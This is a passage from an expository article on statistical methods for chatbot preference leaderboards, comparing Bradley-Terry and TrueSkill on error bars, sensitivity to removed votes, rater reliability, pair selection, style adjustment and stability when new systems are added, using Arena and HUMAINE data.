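Robust errors also stay the same when every vote is counted twice to handle ties, as long as the results from each vote are kept together. In the earlier example, Rowan led Willow by 35 Elo points under the half-win rule. If each vote counts once, the curvature gives a standard error of 35 points. Chatbot Arena's version of the rule doubles every count. This leaves the lead unchanged, but the standard error from the curvature falls to 25 points because the software treats each vote as two separate results.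 The robust error is 29 points in both versions.

Bootstrapping serves the same purpose. To allow for differences between raters, analysts draw raters at random from the original group, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with. They include all of a rater's votes each time that rater is drawn, refit the model, and repeat the process many times. The standard deviation of each gap across the refits is its standard error. Analysts can draw prompts instead of raters to allow for shared prompts, but drawing individual votes doesn't allow for either rater differences or shared prompts.

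Analysts can also compare the two models fairly this way, by refitting both to the same resamples and measuring the spread in predicted win rates. For TrueSkill, they should fit repeatedly or average over vote orders within each resample, so that vote order doesn't add to the spread.

The method needs enough groups. One image-compression dataset that Aczel and colleagues analysed had only five raters, too few to show how much people in general differ. They also advise caution with two datasets whose organisers chose later pairs based on earlier results, because resampling the finished votes doesn't repeat that process.

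Resampling cannot detect a bias that affects all the votes in the same way. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, show how large such a bias can be when language models are the judges. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by language models, Gemini 2.5 had a reported win rate of 79.0% with a margin of 2 points under one judge and 49.1% with a margin of 2.5 points under another. Changing the judge moved it from second place to eighth.

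Kargi and Salinas had eight language models each judge about 25,000 comparisons between 55 chatbots from LMArena, then compared the resulting Elo scores with scores from human votes. The average difference ranged from 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. Intervals typically had to be 132 to 261 points wide to cover the human score about 90% of the time. Each chatbot appeared in about 900 comparisons, so sampling noise alone would give an interval of roughly 40 points. The average difference fell to 17.9 points when the judges' scores were turned into calibrated win probabilities instead of plain wins, losses and ties.

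### How few votes can change the leader

Another way to test a ranking is to look for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change it. Huang and colleagues did this for Bradley-Terry leaderboards. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two systems, removed the votes with the most effect, and refitted the model to check whether the order actually changed.

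Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker systems, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

They also tested rankings that account for uncertainty. In these, a system's rank is one plus the number of systems whose bootstrap intervals lie entirely above its own, so several systems can share first place. The table shows how many removals changed the top place in five sets of human votes.

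| Votes | Total | Removals that changed the top score | Removals that changed who holds first place, using intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

MT-Bench had the most robust ranking, which changed only when 2.7% of its votes were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges may be the reason. It also compares only six systems, so fewer of them are close rivals.

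Removing votes at random had much less effect. When they removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes 100 times, the leader stayed the same in 77 trials. In the other datasets, the leader never changed.

The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the top two systems were practically tied. The dataset covers 64 systems, with about 1,800 votes each on average. Removing two surprising defeats from a system with that many votes raises its score by about 1 Elo point, while the score's standard error is about 8. An ordinary error bar for the gap between the top two would already show that their order is unreliable.

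Another reason the percentages are small is that large leaderboards can detect very small leads, which a small share of the votes can always reverse. If a model leads a rival by z standard errors, removing about z/√n of the n votes cancels the lead. For a lead of three standard errors, that is 3% of 10,000 votes but only 0.3% of a million.

Even so, the test identifies the votes that matter most, which an error bar doesn't do. The organisers can then check whether those votes came from a careless person or a faulty prompt. Huang and colleagues present the test as a complement to confidence intervals, which describe random variation between samples.

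Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the test to adding and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena votes, reversing three or adding nine changed the leader. They also took the two systems on either side of a chosen rank in each dataset and measured how many changes it took to lift the lower system's whole confidence interval above the higher system's. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as only swapping the order of their scores.

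These counts are upper limits, because the searches are approximate and may miss a smaller set. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the leader on WebDev Arena with 179 removals, while Huang and colleagues had done it with 18.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

Aczel and colleagues try to reduce the effect of careless votes within the model itself. Their version of Bradley-Terry, called BBQ, gives each rater r a reliability, q, between 0 and 1. The rater makes an informed judgement with probability q and otherwise guesses:

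P(r prefers i to j) = q × λi / (λi + λj) + (1 − q) / 2

The fit alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current estimates to calculate the chance that each vote was informed. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the result, that chance is:

q × p / (q × p + (1 − q) / 2)

It then updates the worths and reliabilities, weighting each vote by this chance. If a rater has a reliability of 0.8, a vote for a system with a 90% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.88, while a vote for its opponent gets 0.44. The surprising defeats that decided first place in the Chatbot Arena test would therefore get less weight. Priors on the worths and reliabilities keep the estimates stable when a rater has cast few votes.

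The researchers compared BBQ with Bayes-BT, which is Bradley-Terry with a prior but no rater reliabilities, and Crowd-BT, which includes reliabilities but fits them by a gradient method. They drew bootstrap samples of raters and counted how often each method picked the same best system as a reference ranking. They drew 10,000 samples for most datasets and 1,000 for HUMAINE, which has more than 100,000 votes on chatbots. ConHa and IHQ contain votes on image-compression systems.

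| Votes | Bayes-BT | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| ConHa | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| IHQ, all raters | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| IHQ, screened raters | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| IHQ, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

The screened raters had passed checks of their eyesight and displays. BBQ's advantage was largest with unscreened raters, but Bayes-BT with screened raters did far better than BBQ with unscreened ones. The two methods differed much less in their full rankings than in their choice of winner. With unscreened raters, agreement with the reference ranking (Kendall's tau) was 0.843 for BBQ and 0.837 for Bayes-BT.

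Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, which sells rating services based on such models and paid for the IHQ study. They disclose both facts. The reference for IHQ was the official leaderboard of an image-compression contest. For ConHa, it was the ranking from the full set of votes, so the ConHa result measures stability rather than accuracy.

They also tested the error bars by simulating votes on equally good systems. At the 99% confidence level, a well-calibrated method should report a difference between such systems 1% of the time. BBQ and Crowd-BT did so slightly less often, and Bayes-BT did so only about 0.1% of the time, which means its intervals were too wide. Ordinary Bradley-Terry error bars can therefore be too wide as well as too narrow. BBQ assumes that votes are independent once the raters' reliabilities are known, so it does not correct for shared prompts.

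BBQ also treats disagreement as a sign of guessing. If most voters like long answers, a careful person who consistently prefers short ones will get a low reliability score, and that person's votes will count less. This is reasonable when raters are judging which compressed image looks closest to the original, but harder to justify for chatbots, where people can want different things from an answer.

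## Which model copes better when votes and systems keep arriving?

The operators of a live leaderboard must update its scores as votes arrive, choose which two systems to show next, and publish a ranking. TrueSkill suits updating scores and choosing pairs, because each vote changes only two systems' numbers and σ shows which systems need more votes. Bradley-Terry suits the published ranking, because it is fitted to all the votes at once. Chatbot Arena runs without TrueSkill, while HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research-participant company Prolific, uses TrueSkill to choose pairs and Bradley-Terry to rank systems.

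### Speed and adaptation

TrueSkill updates its ratings with a few lines of arithmetic, however many votes came before. Bradley-Terry has to be refitted to all the votes, but the extra work is manageable. LMArena reports that its current software runs more than 30 times faster than the old version, partly because it calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of by bootstrap. A site that updates its leaderboard once a day also gains little from being able to update it after every vote.

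Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the online version of Bradley-Terry, which keeps running scores, adapts when votes shift, while a full fit averages over the change. They used the online version for RedTeam Arena, which ranks models, players and target phrases together, and the full fit for Agent Arena, which ranks agents and their tools. Operators can make a full fit adapt by dropping old votes or giving them less weight.

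### How Arena chooses pairs and weights votes

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena, is now simply Arena. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues drew each pair at random, but favoured pairs whose confidence interval would shrink most with one more vote:

chance of choosing pair a ∝ √(Sa / na) − √(Sa / (na + 1))

Here na is the number of votes on the pair so far, and Sa measures how much individual votes on it vary. Sargent and colleagues, who simulated the rule, set Sa to p(1 − p), where p is one side's share of the votes. An evenly split pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 400. A pair that splits 90–10 is 60% as likely to come up next as an even pair with the same number of votes, and in the long run it receives about 82% as many votes. The rule therefore spreads votes fairly evenly, with somewhat more going to close contests.

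Chiang and colleagues tested the rule on votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to 213,576 real votes. Estimating the pairs' win rates to a chosen precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random pairs. The rule made less difference for the Bradley-Terry scores, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200, probably because each score already draws on evidence from many pairs.

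The fit then corrects for the uneven schedule by giving more weight to votes on rarely chosen pairs. When Daynauth and colleagues tried a weighted fit on Arena votes, the result barely changed.

Under the current policy, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public system's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and the users' experience. A new system needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. With 1,000 decided votes against equally good opponents of known strength, its score would have a standard error of about 11 Elo points. If people cast the votes before the system's public release, the score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. New systems arrive often, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists additions on three consecutive days in October 2026.

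The policy also states that reweighting keeps the scores "unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. But reweighting can only adjust votes that exist, and many pairs are never compared because Arena retires old systems. For those pairs, the scores depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption, as they did for Alder and Dogwood in the first invented example.

Arena now gives each system a unique rank by score, along with the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. These ranges can be very wide. In October 2026, Sargent and colleagues found that the top system in Arena's mathematics ranking had a range of 1 to 29, and that the ranges for the top five covered 27 places on average.

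### The style adjustment

People tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that first ran the site, therefore introduced an adjustment for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. It has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, who use the same formula:

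ln(odds that A beats B) = θA − θB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4

Each z compares the two answers on one feature. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, standardised across all the votes. The fit estimates the γ values together with the strengths. In 2024, Arena's γ for length was 0.249, and the other three were 0.031 or less. Between equal systems, an answer one standard deviation longer on this measure would therefore win about 56% of votes, the same boost as a 43-point Elo lead.

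The adjustment can change the result of a close contest. In *RSI Arena*, AI agents trained chatbots, and visitors compared them with one that Nvidia had trained. The adjustment cut the Nvidia chatbot's lead over the best of the others from 21 points (1,182 to 1,161) to one (1,095 to 1,094).

An adjusted score estimates how the systems would compare if their answers had the same length and format. The adjustment can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the extra content in a longer answer, so it may also remove credit for real quality. Arena's *FAQ* gives the ease of adding style features as one reason for using Bradley-Terry. TrueSkill's standard update has no style terms, though someone could add them.

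### HUMAINE uses both models

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 systems. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two unnamed systems at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner or a tie on four qualities and overall.

*HUMAINE* (2025) divided its participants into 22 overlapping groups by age, ethnicity and politics in each country, and ran a separate TrueSkill tournament for each group. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons. The 28 systems form 378 pairs, so an even schedule would have given each pair only five to seven comparisons per group. TrueSkill instead directed comparisons to the pairs with the least certain outcomes, which the paper describes as systems of similar skill.

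For the final ranking, Petrova and colleagues set aside the TrueSkill ratings and fitted one model to the comparisons from all the tournaments. The advantage of system i over system j for a particular voter is:

η = θi − θj + (ui − uj) / √3

Here θ is a system's general strength, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and political group. Davidson's tie model then gives the chances of a win, a loss and a tie, with strengths on half the usual scale.

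The model is hierarchical, so it estimates how much groups differ in general and uses this to pull each group's adjustments towards zero. If age groups hardly differ, for example, all the age adjustments will be small. The tie parameter, ν, varies by question because people called a tie in 10% of overall verdicts but 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety.

The researchers had good reasons to use TrueSkill for picking pairs and a joint model for the leaderboard. One person could join several tournaments, such as those for Hispanic people, people aged 18 to 34, and Democrats. Separate TrueSkill ratings don't show which of these identities goes with a preference, but a joint model can estimate the contribution of each. It also lets estimates for small groups draw on data from other groups, and the researchers could weight its results to match the census. TrueSkill's ratings only had to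 be good enough to pick the next pair, where a mistake wastes a few comparisons rather than misleading readers of the leaderboard.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% posterior probability of being the best system. Rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A system's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

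### When earlier votes decide the next pair

Choosing pairs based on earlier votes can bias even a simple win rate. Suppose a new system is exactly as good as its opponent. The site collects two votes and drops the system if it loses both; otherwise it collects two more. On average, the system's win rate is 43.75% instead of 50%, because a system that loses its first two votes gets no chance to raise its rate with later wins.

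Weighting the votes can remove this bias if the site keeps testing the system occasionally. Suppose that after two losses, the system still has a 10% chance of appearing in each of the two remaining rounds, and any vote from those rounds counts ten times. The weighted number of wins, divided by the four rounds, is then 50% on average. The weights also add noise, because a single late win would count as ten wins in four rounds.

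Uneven pairing does lasting damage to Bradley-Terry scores only if the model doesn't fit the voters. Sargent and colleagues measured this damage by using a reward model, a program that scores answers, to simulate votes on real answers from ten systems. Each trial had 10,000 votes, and every pairing rule chose a pair completely at random 10% of the time.

The table shows how often a 90% confidence interval contained the true gap between two systems, for whichever of the 45 pairs did worst.

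| How the site chose pairs | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the top five systems | 40% | 88% |
| More often when scores were close | 50% | 87% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| A version of Arena's 2025 rule, favouring the top 30% | 72% | 88% |

Arena's 2024 rule did little harm because it spreads votes almost evenly. Favouring chatbots with close scores, which is nearer to HUMAINE's method, did much more harm. HUMAINE's published formulas contain no selection weights, so its error bars rely on its statistical model being right. The 50% figure doesn't apply directly to HUMAINE, though, because its model allows for differences between groups of voters.

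Choosing pairs adaptively can still help. In another simulation, the researchers tried to establish which of ten systems was best and rule out the other nine. Using weights in both cases, they succeeded in 38% of trials with random pairs and in 52% when they concentrated on pairs that could settle the question. Success rose to 74% when they added a language model's predictions of the votes and used the simulated human votes to correct the predictions' bias.

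Sargent and colleagues also proved that as the chance of choosing a pair shrinks to zero, its win rate becomes harder to estimate, even with help from a language model. A TrueSkill program that always picks the most uncertain pair has this problem, because it gives every other pair no chance of selection. The version for translation contests picks opponents at random and could supply the selection probabilities needed to weight the votes, but votes on very unlikely pairs would need enormous weights.

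### Is TrueSkill steadier when a system joins?

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, chose TrueSkill for their benchmark because its scores moved less when a new system arrived. The benchmark ranks language models by their debates with each other rather than by human votes. One model defends the official answer to an exam question, another argues for a different answer, and GPT-4o picks the winner without knowing which answer is official.

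Each pair of the eleven reference models debated 50 questions twice, switching sides, for a total of 5,500 debates. Cao and Zhao then added a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on the test questions. The score of the top model, DeepSeek V3, rose from 1963.0 to 1981.0 under Bradley-Terry and fell from 492.0 to 489.4 under TrueSkill. The researchers took this as evidence that TrueSkill is more stable.

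The shifts of 18 and 2.6 points can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. The Bradley-Terry scale is also unusual. Its scores fit 400 times the natural log of strength, a conversion that gives 759 expected wins for DeepSeek V3, exactly the number it won. On the usual Elo scale, the 18-point shift would be about 8 points.

The next table therefore divides each shift by the range of the eleven reference scores before the newcomer joined.

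| | Bradley-Terry | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the reference scores | 948 | 210.3 |
| DeepSeek V3's shift | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3's shift, relative to the average reference | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Average size of a shift, relative to the average reference | 0.14% | 0.22% |

TrueSkill's advantage shrinks from about sevenfold to about one and a half times, and the remaining advantage comes from the choice of zero point. The Bradley-Terry scores average 1,500 before and after the change. The newcomer scored 1,244, so the eleven references had to rise by about 23 points each to keep that average. Once this shared rise is removed, DeepSeek V3 moved about twice as far under TrueSkill as under Bradley-Terry. Holding the average of the original eleven constant, or the score of one reference, would have prevented the shared rise.

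Some of the remaining movement was justified. The newcomer won 46% of its debates against the original Llama 3.1 8B and 16% against DeepSeek V3. These results suggest that the two references are closer than their earlier debates implied, and Bradley-Terry narrowed the gap from 720 points to 710. If the newcomer had met only one reference, a Bradley-Terry fit without a prior would have left every gap between the references unchanged, because the newcomer's strength alone could account for the result. TrueSkill would still have moved that reference, though only slightly if its σ was small.

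The order of the eleven references stayed the same under both methods and matched their total wins. One newcomer in one set of debates can't show how either method would behave on a chatbot leaderboard, but this example gives no reason to prefer TrueSkill.

### The ACL 2025 advice

Daynauth and colleagues (ACL 2025) offer more general advice on choosing a method. They compared Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain. The Markov chain imagines a walker that moves between systems, tending towards winners, and scores each system by how often the walker visits it. They judged each method by how well it predicted new results, how sensitive it was to its settings, and how well it preserved the order within groups of three systems. If most voters preferred A to B and B to C, the final ranking should place A above B and B above C.

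| Triples kept in order | Chatbot Arena | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% |

Bradley-Terry did best on both sets of votes, but its lead in the controlled test was tiny. If that test used 120 triples, which would fit the percentages, Bradley-Terry kept only four more in order than Glicko did.

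When Daynauth and colleagues tried 100 values of each method's main setting, Elo's predictions varied most. Its rankings also remained unstable even after more than 1,000 shuffles of the votes. Glicko was much steadier. The researchers credit Bradley-Terry with having no settings, although analysts still have to choose a tie rule, weights and perhaps a prior.

They advise against Elo. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small datasets and for large ones with evenly distributed comparisons, and Glicko for large, uneven ones. They worry that a new system with a few early wins could rank too high under Bradley-Terry, whereas Glicko tracks how uncertain each rating is. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) goes further, saying that Bradley-Terry could be accurate only when comparisons are evenly distributed.

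The results only partly support this advice. On the large, uneven Arena dataset, Bradley-Terry kept far more triples in order than Glicko. Glicko's advantage there was in prediction, where it scored 0.88 against Bradley-Terry's 0.82.

Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's lower score to overrating strong systems. Overrating would lower the score because their measure compares predicted and actual numbers of wins. For example, predicting 95 wins for a system that gets 80 scores 0.91. However, a completed Bradley-Terry fit matches each system's total wins, so it shouldn't overrate GPT-4 Turbo overall on a random sample of similar votes. Yet GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.82 under Bradley-Terry, compared with 0.95 under Elo. A fitting or conversion error could explain this, such as putting natural-log strengths into the chess formula without rescaling them.

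The comparison included Glicko but not TrueSkill, so the advice supports TrueSkill only by analogy. A leaderboard's operators can also keep new systems from ranking too high after a few lucky wins without changing the model, by adding a prior or by requiring a minimum number of votes, as Arena does.
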